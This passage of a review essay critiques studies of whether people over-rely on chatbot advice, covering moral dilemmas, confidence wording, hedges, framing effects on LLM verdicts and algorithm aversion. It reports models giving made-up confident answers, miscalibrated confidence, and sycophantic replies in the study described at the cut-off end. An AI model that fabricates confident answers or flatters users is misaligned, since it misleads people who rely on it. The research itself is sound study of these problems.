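Selfish advice had more influence in the study by Landes and colleagues, whereas altruistic advice changed more minds in Wolff's experiment. The two results are compatible because Wolff compared people who started on the selfish side with those who started on the altruistic side, while Landes and colleagues averaged over everyone. Most people probably leaned towards altruism to begin with, so selfish advice contradicted more of them and had more scope to change their answers.

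The third study tested whether the chatbot's reasons mattered, since its record appeared not to. It gave 663 people the useful version of AdviceAI and then one of three kinds of selfish advice. One group read the same reasons as before. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make the advice equally long, a control that Krügel and colleagues had not used. The third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply.

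The bare recommendation moved people 7 points towards the selfish option. The good reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more. The absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

They conclude that people defer to the chatbot, but judge each answer separately. People check that the advice contains nothing obviously wrong and accept it because it "seems good enough", without needing to respect the chatbot or appreciate its argument. Most participants, however, claimed that the chatbot hadn't affected them, and they mostly rejected the idea that a recommendation alone was a reason to change their answer. Those who had read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink.

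### Does this amount to deference?

The evidence that reasons don't matter is weaker than the evidence that the chatbot's record doesn't matter. Good reasons moved people about 3 points further than no reasons did, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The true benefit could be zero, but it could also be 7 points, which would double the effect of a bare recommendation.

The advice without stated reasons also implied one. Its summary of the laptop dilemma repeated that the uncle had offered $200 and that the laptop might sell for $300 online, and the extra $100 is the main reason to back out of the deal. As in the bridge case, readers could easily work out the argument themselves.

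There is also a combination that Landes and colleagues didn't test.

| | Advice with reasons | Advice without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot with a good record** | Moved people | Moved people |
| **Chatbot with a bad record** | Moved people | Not tested |

Every combination tested gave participants either a decent argument or a decent advisor. People might therefore consider the reasons when there are some and rely on the advisor's record when there are none. They would then defer only part of the time but still produce the same three results. The untested combination is a recommendation without reasons from the chatbot that had suggested interpretive dance. If it influenced participants as much as the others did, neither the reasons nor the chatbot's record could explain why.

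Krügel's experiment comes close to this test, because its participants gave ChatGPT little moral authority and still followed its advice when it gave no reasons. But doubting an advisor's moral authority is different from having seen it give bad advice. The participants saw only one answer, and most had no evidence from the experiment that ChatGPT was a poor advisor.

On current evidence, a recommendation alone is usually enough to sway people when they can easily see why someone might make it. Researchers don't yet know whether these people defer to the advisor or think of the reason themselves.

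### An experiment in which explanations mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that an explanation made a large difference. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a participant hears other people agree on a wrong answer before giving his own. Their 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley cases. In 12 of these, the advisor's answer conflicted with what people normally say.

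The researchers divided the participants into four groups. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, four of them before the participant spoke. A second group heard an AI give only an answer, and a third heard an AI give the same answer with a sentence or two of justification, for example that one option "preserves more lives". A control group judged the dilemmas without advice.

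The researchers used an index on which a lower score is supposed to mean more conformity. The group with human company scored 1.12, the group whose AI explained itself scored 1.23, and the group whose AI gave no explanation scored 1.56. This last score was about 0.8 standard deviations higher than each of the others, a large effect. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that explains itself influences people about as much as a unanimous human group.

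That conclusion is shaky. Each group had only about 41 people, so the comparison between the AI that explained its answer and the human majority has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, nearly as large as the difference between that AI and the one that gave no explanation. The AI was also simulated by a human assistant who played recorded clips in a robotic voice, so it was less fluent than a real chatbot. The researchers all work at a laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, though they declare no conflict of interest.

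The index is a more serious problem because the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. One description is the share of the 12 dilemmas in which a participant agreed with the advisor. The other is the average distance between a participant's answers and "predicted" answers taken from the control group, with a smaller distance counting as more conformity. But the control group had no advice, and the advisors' answers were meant to contradict the control group's, so a participant who stays close to the control group has resisted the advisor. Taken literally, the second description would reverse the result and make the bare AI the most influential.

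The interviews suggest that the researchers' interpretation is right. Participants who heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as not trained enough. One participant who heard explanations had thought an act "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that everyone involved was in the same position. But the researchers used the interviews only as illustrations, so the interviews can't replace a clear measure.

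Participants also wrote down their answers after saying them aloud. In the group with human company, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the explained AI and 0.8% for the bare AI. Venerina and colleagues infer that human company changed only what people said, while the explained AI changed what they thought. The inference about human company is convincing, but the one about the explained AI is less so, because people's spoken and written answers also match when nothing has influenced them, as seems to have happened with the bare AI.

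If explanations really did matter in this experiment but not in Krügel's, the most plausible reason is that the answers here were stranger. Suppose a chatbot tells Dana, without explanation, to report Tom. She can easily guess why. If it tells her to apologise to Tom instead, she will probably assume that it has misunderstood her, and a sentence of explanation could remove that suspicion. In Krügel's experiment, most people reject pushing the man off the bridge, but they can see why someone would recommend it. This would fit the "good enough" rule, on which people accept an answer unless something looks wrong.

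Repetition may have made the answers seem stranger. Venerina's participants heard a dozen unusual answers from the same machine, enough to convince many that it was faulty, while Krügel's saw only one answer. With such small groups, the difference in results could also be partly chance. An experiment could test whether strangeness explains it by giving people common and uncommon verdicts, each with and without reasons. If it does, reasons should make people more likely to follow the uncommon verdicts but not the common ones.

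### Advice that matches a person's values

So far, a good reason has meant one that most people would find relevant, but a reason may also appeal to one person and not to another. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates agreement with a person's values from agreement with their decision. Its 121 participants, from the US and the UK, completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with advice from three chatbots. One chatbot recommended the option that the participant's values seemed to favour and appealed to those values. Another recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

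For example, a participant who values friendship over achievement might read about someone deciding whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare a work presentation. The third chatbot would advise staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

Participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that shared their values but made the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may want a different perspective, as long as it starts from what they care about.

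This doesn't show that people care about reasons more than answers. If shared reasons were attractive in themselves, participants should have clearly preferred the chatbot that matched both their reasons and their decision to the one that matched only their decision, and they didn't. The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Someone who values friendship might still have wanted to stay at home and prepare, so some of the "opposite" advice may have been what people hoped to hear. Choosing to ask a chatbot also doesn't show that someone would accept its advice.

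The preference faded when participants imagined using the chatbots for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants. Participants could now also refuse all three chatbots. They did so in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only advise them, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The advising and acting questions covered the same six tasks, so the chatbot's role must explain the rise from 12% to 38%. The drafting question covered different situations, so its figure is harder to compare.

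People with a stronger preference for one value over its rival refused AI help more often. The third of participants with the weakest preferences refused advice 5% of the time and drafting 16% of the time. The third with the strongest preferences refused advice 17% of the time and drafting 41% of the time. Krügel and colleagues argue that people with firm moral convictions are less likely to depend on a chatbot. These figures offer some support for that, but they concern people's imagined choices about whether to use AI, not how much its advice influences them.

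People may also accept an AI's answer because they already believe it. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) tested this in three studies with 804 participants. The AI was a program that detects unusual patterns, not a chatbot. In one scenario, it flagged a bank manager who had rejected an unusually large number of mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it flagged a judge who had ruled unusually often against companies accused of pollution. Participants said whether the flagged person should be investigated.

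People were more willing to act on the AI's finding when it suited their politics, even after adjustment for their general attitude to AI. In the first study, the average participant was 0.59 standard deviations less willing to act on a finding that suited conservatives than on one that suited liberals. This gap was about 0.28 for someone one standard deviation more conservative than average and about 0.90 for someone one standard deviation more liberal. In the third study, people's views on gay rights and the environment had a similar effect. People with a more positive attitude to AI trusted it more and thought it fairer, but weren't reliably more willing to act on its findings.

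Some of this is reasonable, because the program reported only that a pattern was unusual, and participants had to decide whether it was wrong. Someone who thinks polluters deserve to lose in court has little reason to investigate a judge who often rules against them. Liu and Moore did not test a human investigator for comparison, so people might have reacted the same way to one.

People may be more willing to accept advice that agrees with their prior beliefs, and few would carefully check an argument when they already like its conclusion. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, people rated altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 for quality and selfish advice at 39, although the same model wrote both. However, agreement with prior beliefs can't explain the experiments in which advice changed people's minds.

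### Is advice a way to avoid responsibility?

Krügel suggests that people use advice to escape a dilemma. This could mean that they want relief from a painful choice, or that they want someone else to be responsible for it.

If people want relief, advice should influence them more on harder choices and make choosing less unpleasant. Tamura's participants were more likely to reverse their judgement when they had found a dilemma difficult, though someone who is unsure also has better reasons to listen. Venerina and colleagues measured mood before and after the dilemmas and found that negative feelings rose in all four groups, with no detectable difference between people who had advice and people who had none. One participant said that choosing would have been harder without the AI. The mood result is only weak evidence against relief, because the groups were small and the advice was meant to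 contradict people's usual views.

A stronger objection is that answers given without reasons also sway people when there is no moral dilemma to escape. Sergeeva's participants, for instance, often moved towards an AI's unexplained verdicts on health claims. Landes and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that people save effort by checking advice only as much as seems necessary. This would apply to health claims and computer code as well as to moral dilemmas.

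People may also follow an AI's advice to avoid responsibility, and some research suggests that AI can help them do this. Liu and Moore cite Dong and Bocian (2024), who found that people assign moral responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites Köbis and colleagues (2025), who found that delegating to AI can increase dishonest behaviour. Both findings concern blame and conduct, so they don't show that people adopt an AI's moral judgement to avoid blame.

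The advice experiments give little sign that people follow AI advice to pass on responsibility. Someone with that motive should say that she followed the advisor, but Krügel's and Landes's participants mostly said that the advice had made no difference. People were also least willing to use a chatbot when it would act for them, which is when they could most easily say that the decision wasn't theirs. They may have worried that they would still be blamed for its mistakes.

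These participants had little blame to avoid, however, because they judged imaginary cases anonymously and nobody asked them to defend their answers. Dana's friend may ask why she reported him, and she might be tempted to answer, "The chatbot said I should." To test whether that temptation affects how people use advice, an experimenter would have to give participants a real decision about another person and tell some of them in advance that they would have to explain it to that person.

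## Do people defer more to AI answers that sound confident?

The chatbot could have told Dana "I'm 90% sure you should report him", "You should definitely report him" or just "You should report him". It could also have set out the considerations and left the verdict to her. The 90% is an estimate that might be too high or too low, while "definitely" only adds emphasis. The plain sentence has neither, but it still gives her a firm answer to an open question.

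An experimenter can test the effects of a stated probability, a confident tone and a definite answer separately. To test a stated probability, she shows everyone the same verdict and reasons but assigns the number (say 60% or 90%) at random. To test tone, she adds "definitely" or "I think" to the same sentence. In both tests, the extra deference is the difference between two advice effects. If the advice effect is 30 points with "definitely" and 20 points with "I think" (invented figures), the confident wording added 10 points. Testing a definite answer requires a different measure, because people who got no verdict have nothing to agree with. The experimenter can let everyone answer "I don't know" and compare how many do so with and without a verdict.

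A hedged verdict is a weaker claim and deserves less weight, so someone who changes their view less when an AI says "I think" isn't necessarily thinking more independently. Extra deference to a confident verdict is over-reliance only if the confidence is unwarranted.

### An answer in place of "I don't know"

The best evidence on definite answers comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could also see an AI's answer, which appeared automatically in Study 4 and on request in the other experiments. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would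 make up answers. After the first experiment, they used recorded answers from the model instead of live ones.

In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
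| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". Without pay, they got about a third as many answers right as without the AI. Yet in Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 without pay and from 38 to 74 with pay.

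Unpaid participants seem to have copied nearly every answer. One of the 18 recorded answers was correct (a green turtle). Another gave the colour of a football kit as white with blue trim, and someone who wrote "white" would have scored a point. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 6% to 11%, which is about what these participants got.

In Study 4, the share of wrong answers among unpaid participants rose from 38% to 92%. About 33 points of that increase correspond to fewer people declining to answer and 20 to fewer correct answers, so measuring only correct answers would have missed most of the increase.

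Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In Studies 2 and 3, paid participants consulted the AI less often than unpaid ones (4.9 times instead of 5.4, and 4.5 instead of 5.3, out of six). In all three paid studies, they also got more answers right with the AI than unpaid participants did. But people with the AI still answered "I don't know" less often than those without it, and pay left that gap about as large. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that pay would make people decline to answer more often and that the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of the weakening. In Study 3, paid participants with the AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

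The researchers argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but participants didn't know it was wrong. It is reasonable to expect an AI to know the colour of a cartoon turtle, and someone who has just read an answer has less reason to say that she doesn't know. Participants relied on the advice too much given its quality, but many may have had decent reasons for accepting it. The effect of pay is better evidence of over-reliance. Being paid gave people no new information about the AI, yet it led some of them to do without it or overrule it, so they could have been more careful all along.

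The experiments also can't show whether people defer to AI in particular or to confident wording, because no participants saw the same answers from a person or with hedges. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining to answer, so the effect may come partly from bored participants, who might leave a box empty when they have nothing to copy.

### Undecided about right and wrong

"I don't know" is a useful answer for research on moral advice because a researcher can count it without knowing which verdict is right. Suppose three groups judge whether Dana should report Tom, with these invented results:

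| Advice | "She should" | "She shouldn't" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Report him | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Don't report him | 35% | 55% | 10% |

The advice effect is 20 points, and all of it could come from people who would otherwise have been undecided. A yes-or-no question can't show whether advice swayed undecided people or reversed firm convictions. A slider is not much better, because a rating of 50 might mean that the person thinks the two options are equally good or has no idea which is better.

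One of the two verdicts in the table must be wrong. Whichever it is, the share of people with a mistaken belief in the group that received it is 20 percentage points higher than it would have been without advice.

Still, fewer "I don't know" answers don't always mean over-reliance, because the chatbot may have given undecided people a good reason to choose a side. As with anchoring, the researcher could check this by telling another group that the same chatbot had given the opposite verdict in a different conversation. If people still stopped being undecided, they would probably be giving its verdict too much weight. The researcher should also ask separately what Dana ought to believe and what she ought to do, since a tie-breaker can settle what to do without settling the moral question. The dilemma also has to be hard enough that "I don't know" is a reasonable answer, which it wouldn't be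 if the question were whether to save a drowning child.

Some people may accept a verdict because they dislike being unsure. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, covering moral judgements and other decisions. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more influenced by advice from both ChatGPT and experts, regardless of how much they trusted AI.

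Marcoccia and colleagues expect their result to hold on any subject where an AI readily supplies a confident answer. But they tested only films, and people are more likely to have convictions about moral questions, such as loyalty, than about films. A moral version of the experiment might show a smaller effect because fewer people would start out undecided.

### Numbers and hedges

In Marcoccia's experiments, the AI's answers were all definite. Other researchers have added signs of doubt to see whether people become more careful.

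Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the same answer text, but one group also saw a score for how uncertain the model was about the whole answer. People who saw the score agreed with the AI 66% of the time, compared with 67% for people who didn't, with a margin of error on the difference of about 7 points either way. The score did slightly lower people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5. Because the study compared a score with no score, it can't show whether people would follow an answer marked "90%" more often than the same answer marked "60%".

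More detail about the model's uncertainty didn't make people more cautious either. When the researchers coloured individual words to show how uncertain the model was about each, agreement rose to 73%. When they showed a separate score for each step of the argument, agreement stayed the same but people checked less, clicking on a source link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores.

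Hedges in words seem to work better, if the chatbot expresses the doubt as its own. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) and Villavicencio and colleagues both describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than a more impersonal hedge did. According to *Why Bother Me Again?*, the first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate. The hedges didn't depend on whether the AI was right, so users couldn't have used them to identify wrong answers. They probably helped by prompting people to think or look things up.

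Hedges are more useful when they mark the AI's errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers put hedges on exactly the AI's wrong answers, and people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 69% of the hedges were on errors. Acceptance of hedged wrong answers then fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of hedged right answers fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the answer was right. None of the changes with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty was statistically significant. For moral verdicts, nobody could place the hedges exactly, because that requires knowing which verdicts are wrong.

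*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and had them choose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. In English, they relied on emphatic openings 66% of the time and on hedged ones less often, but they relied most on plain openings such as "The answer is...". Unlike a plain statement, an emphatic phrase may remind people that the AI could be wrong. If so, removing every "definitely" from a chatbot's answers wouldn't make people more careful.

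Even when an answer doesn't indicate confidence, people guess how sure the advisor is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people readily estimate the confidence of a person or an algorithm, and that they take advice in ways consistent with those estimates.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk from emphatic answers by multiplying two rates. In English, GPT-4o was wrong in 11.3% of its emphatic answers to a standard set of exam questions, and people relied on emphatic openings 66.3% of the time:

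0.113 × 0.663 ≈ 0.075.

About 7.5% of emphatic answers would be both wrong and relied on. In Japanese the share was 11.7%, partly because people relied on them more. For moral verdicts, a researcher could measure how often people rely on emphatic answers but not how often those answers are wrong, so she couldn't calculate this share.

Chatbots rarely hedge unless asked to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models favoured decisive answers over expressions of doubt. In a 2023 study, models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Dana could learn almost nothing from such a model's claim to be "90% sure".

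### Tone on moral questions

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how confident an AI's moral verdict sounds while keeping the verdict the same. The closest studies vary other aspects of tone. *Anger Speaks Louder?* (2024) gave participants identical words from AI assistants whose animated speech balloons showed anger, sadness or no emotion, and measured how certain participants felt about their decisions in moral dilemmas.

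*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects how much people follow its advice. The 108 participants rated four dilemmas from 0 to 100, including one about a junior accountant who discovers that her boss is misreporting expenses. A chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing in an impersonal, warm or "we're in this together" style, then recommended a rating 12 to 23 points from their own. Participants could argue with it before rating the dilemma again. The average weight of advice was 0.19 for the impersonal style, 0.26 for the warm style and 0.14 for the "we're in this together" style, differences that could easily be due to chance.

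We can learn little about warmth from this result, because participants didn't find the warm chatbot any warmer than the impersonal one. In an exploratory analysis, people who had been unsure of their first rating moved their ratings further with the warm chatbot than with the impersonal one. That would fit a finding in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) that, on factual questions, people agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. But the subgroup result needs a new test, since comparing enough subgroups will turn up some difference by chance.

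The thesis's pilot, in which 12 people argued with a chatbot that never changed its recommendation, is more relevant to confidence. In about 27% of the 45 usable trials, participants moved away from the chatbot's advice, and some called it stubborn. "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too," one wrote. The pilot had no comparison chatbot that could change its recommendation, so this is only a hint that a firm moral verdict can push people away from it.

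The factual experiments can't settle whether hedging makes moral advice less influential. Their participants mostly had no opinion of their own, and when a hedge made them doubtful they could look up the answer. Dana can look up her employer's rules but not whether they matter more than a friendship. The experimenters could also check whether doubt made people more accurate. *Limitations of Computational Morality* similarly says that researchers can test the safety of AI systems that detect cancer, but that it is unclear what the test would be for chatbots that give moral advice. Even if hedging did make moral advice less influential, the factual results wouldn't show that this was an improvement.

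### What "90% sure" could mean

Another problem is that confidence in a moral verdict can mean different things. Suppose the chatbot's answer to Dana is "I'm 90% sure you should report Tom." The 90% could be confidence in the facts, for example that Tom hasn't already confessed to the finance office. It could be confidence in the principle that honesty towards an employer matters more here than loyalty to a friend, taking the facts as given. Or it could be the share of people who would say she should report him.

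Suppose that reporting Tom is right only if he hasn't confessed and honesty outweighs loyalty. Before asking the chatbot, Dana thinks there is an 80% chance that he hasn't confessed and a 60% chance that honesty outweighs loyalty. Treating the two as independent, she puts the chance that she should report him at 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. If she fully accepts the chatbot's number, her new estimate depends on what she thinks that number refers to.

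| What the 90% is about | Dana's calculation | Chance that she should report Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
| The principle | 0.8 × 0.9 | 72% |
| How many people agree | 0.8 × 0.75 | 60% |

The last row needs another assumption, because a majority can be wrong. Here Dana thinks that when nine in ten people agree on a principle like this one, they are right three times out of four.

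The same "90% sure" therefore justifies a move of 6, 24 or 12 points, depending on how she reads it, and none of these readings takes her to 90%. If she ended up 90% sure that she should report Tom, and the chatbot had given her no reason to change her other estimates, she would have given its answer too much weight by her own standards. An experimenter could test for over-reliance on moral questions in this way, by asking people for their separate estimates first, telling them what the chatbot's number referred to, and comparing their final answer with the one their own estimates support.

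The numbers also differ in how well Dana could check them. The finance office knows whether Tom has confessed, but the chatbot has only what she typed, so she has little reason to give up her own 80%. A survey could show whether 90% of people agree. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 90% by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast. There is no such count for moral principles, so the reading that would move Dana furthest has the least support.

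Some people seem to treat an AI's factual claims differently from its moral principles. In the study by Tossell and colleagues, one cadet advised by a robot wrote that it "probably has some decent informational backing", but didn't completely trust its moral reasoning. That cadet might accept the robot's 90% confidence about how many people an attack would kill, but ignore the same confidence about whether civilians should come first.

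## How does framing change the advice and people's reliance on it?

Dana asked whether she should report Tom. She could have asked whether she should keep quiet about him, which is the same choice. If the chatbot's advice depended on which question she typed, that would be a framing effect. Framing is a change in how someone presents a dilemma, an advisor or a piece of advice that doesn't change the morally relevant facts. It affects over-reliance in two ways. Advice that changes with the wording of the question deserves less weight than it seems to, and the way an advisor is described may change how much weight people give to the same advice.

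### The wording of the dilemma

Suppose a model answers yes 40% of the time when the question is whether Dana should report Tom, and 30% of the time when the question is whether she should keep quiet (invented figures). A no to the second question is advice to report him. The model therefore recommends reporting in 40% of its answers to one question and 70% of its answers to the other. If y₁ and y₂ are the two shares of yes answers, the gap is

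(1 − y₂) − y₁ = 1 − (y₁ + y₂),

or 30 points here. It is zero only when the two shares add up to 100%. A gap like this is an error on any moral view, so a researcher can measure it without knowing whether Dana should report Tom.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models leaned towards "no" in this way. It also found a bias towards inaction, which is detected with a different comparison. Suppose the expenses software has already drafted a report on Tom and will send it tonight unless Dana cancels it. An advisor who thinks the finance office should know would tell her to file a report in the original case and to leave the draft alone in this one. An advisor biased towards inaction would tell her to do nothing in both cases. The bias towards inaction is less clearly an error than the bias towards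 "no", because some philosophers think doing something is morally different from letting it happen.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), a news article by Dolan, describes the first of four studies, which compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models and the people answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people.

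The second study reworded the dilemmas and added 474 participants. The models again favoured "no" and inaction, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third study found the same difference with everyday conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was the only model that didn't lean towards "no".

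The last study suggests where the biases come from. A version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text had neither bias, nor did a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. The version further trained as a chatbot had both. Maier told Dolan that companies shape their chatbots according to what they and their users consider good behaviour, and that this process seems to have introduced the biases. This evidence comes from one family of models, and newer models have since replaced all those in the study.

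Cheung and colleagues tested only the advice, not its effect on people. But the contradictory trolley answers in Krügel's experiments also came from rewording a question, and those answers influenced people in both directions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

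People who ask for advice usually tell a story instead of choosing between labelled options. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how stable AI verdicts on such stories are. An AI rewrote each of 2,939 conflicts from the same forum in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

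| Change to the story | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | A different time of day | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| First person, without the forum's language | The story ends with "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Third person | The narrator becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

Some verdicts would have changed even without the edits. When the models judged each original story three times, the three verdicts did not all match in 8.3% of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts little more than chance did. Their comparison makes the models look slightly more stable than they are, because three attempts give more opportunities for a mismatch than the single attempt at each edited story. If chance changes were counted the same way as changes after an edit, they would probably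 affect about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts, so the surface edits had at most a small effect.

Changing the voice had a much larger effect. It tended to shift verdicts from blaming one party to blaming everyone or no one. The rewritten stories still gave only the narrator's side, so they don't show what would happen if the other party told the story. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which the researchers adapted to each format.

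Changing the instructions alone could have an even larger effect. When a model had to give its explanation before its verdict rather than after, 22.8% of its verdicts changed. When it got the story with no instructions, as it would from most users, 55% changed. In a sample of 1,200 stories balanced across the four verdicts, the models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when they had to choose a verdict first, but 9.2% when they could answer freely. The free answers often offered support and practical advice instead, and about a fifth of those given to unedited stories contained no verdict. Across all the changes of instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 went the other way.

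Another model sorted the free answers into five categories. Human readers agreed only moderately on which category an answer belonged in (kappa 0.57), but agreed better on whether it blamed the narrator at all (0.76). The broad result is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. That result also means a model's score on a multiple-choice test of moral judgement is a poor predictor of how the model will respond to someone who just describes a personal problem.

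Irrelevant details can also change a verdict, at least in small models. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short passages about unrelated experiences, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. With an unpleasant passage, Llama-3.2-3B became over 30% less likely to choose the moral option, even when the right choice was obvious. Most of that drop came from adding any passage at all, because neutral and pleasant passages also made this model choose the moral option less often. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered moral choices by only about 10% in the model they affected most. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, hardly changed its judgements of other people's conduct. People who use a leading chatbot therefore have less reason to worry about mentioning irrelevant details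 than about how they ask the question.

### The description of the advisor

People may value the same advice less when they learn that it comes from an AI. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice even when a machine's advice is as good or better.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They also asked GPT-4 for advice on each dilemma, giving the model one of Appiah's replies as an example of style.

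In a pilot in autumn 2023, the researchers recruited 100 people online, 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, and didn't tell them who had written the advice. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that chance could easily explain. The others compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The online participants chose it in 59.6% of cases, the experts in 55.5% and the students in 51.3%, but only the online participants' figure was reliably above half.

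The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups saw both pieces of advice, with or without their sources, and chose the more useful one.

| What participants saw | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
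| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. But the first group answered a different question from the other two, and the researchers acknowledge that this may partly explain the rise from 27.4% to 46.8%. Someone can prefer to consult a person and still find the AI's paragraph more useful. The last two groups answered the same question, and naming the sources made people about 7 percentage points less likely to choose the AI's advice.

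The ratings suggest that much of this difference came from respect for the expert. In the researchers' statistical model, naming the sources raised the score for Appiah's advice from 4.94 to 5.18 and lowered GPT-4's from 5.05 to 4.90, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Comparing GPT-4 with an ordinary person might have shown less aversion to AI advice.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri report what looks like a stronger bias against AI. People and two early GPT-3.5 models answered 60 scenarios, including the switch and bridge cases. In the main experiments, 153 new participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. They agreed more often with answers they thought a person had written. Yet in dilemmas like the bridge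 case, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with answers people had actually written.

However, participants saw the answers without labels, so this isn't evidence that an AI label puts people off. They may have disagreed with an answer because they thought an AI wrote it, or guessed that an AI wrote it because they disagreed. They earned a bonus for each correct guess, so they had reason to use any clue, including a cold or clumsy argument.

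*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether a label changes how much advice influences people, which none of the results above shows. In one experiment, 801 Americans imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that the reply came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI.

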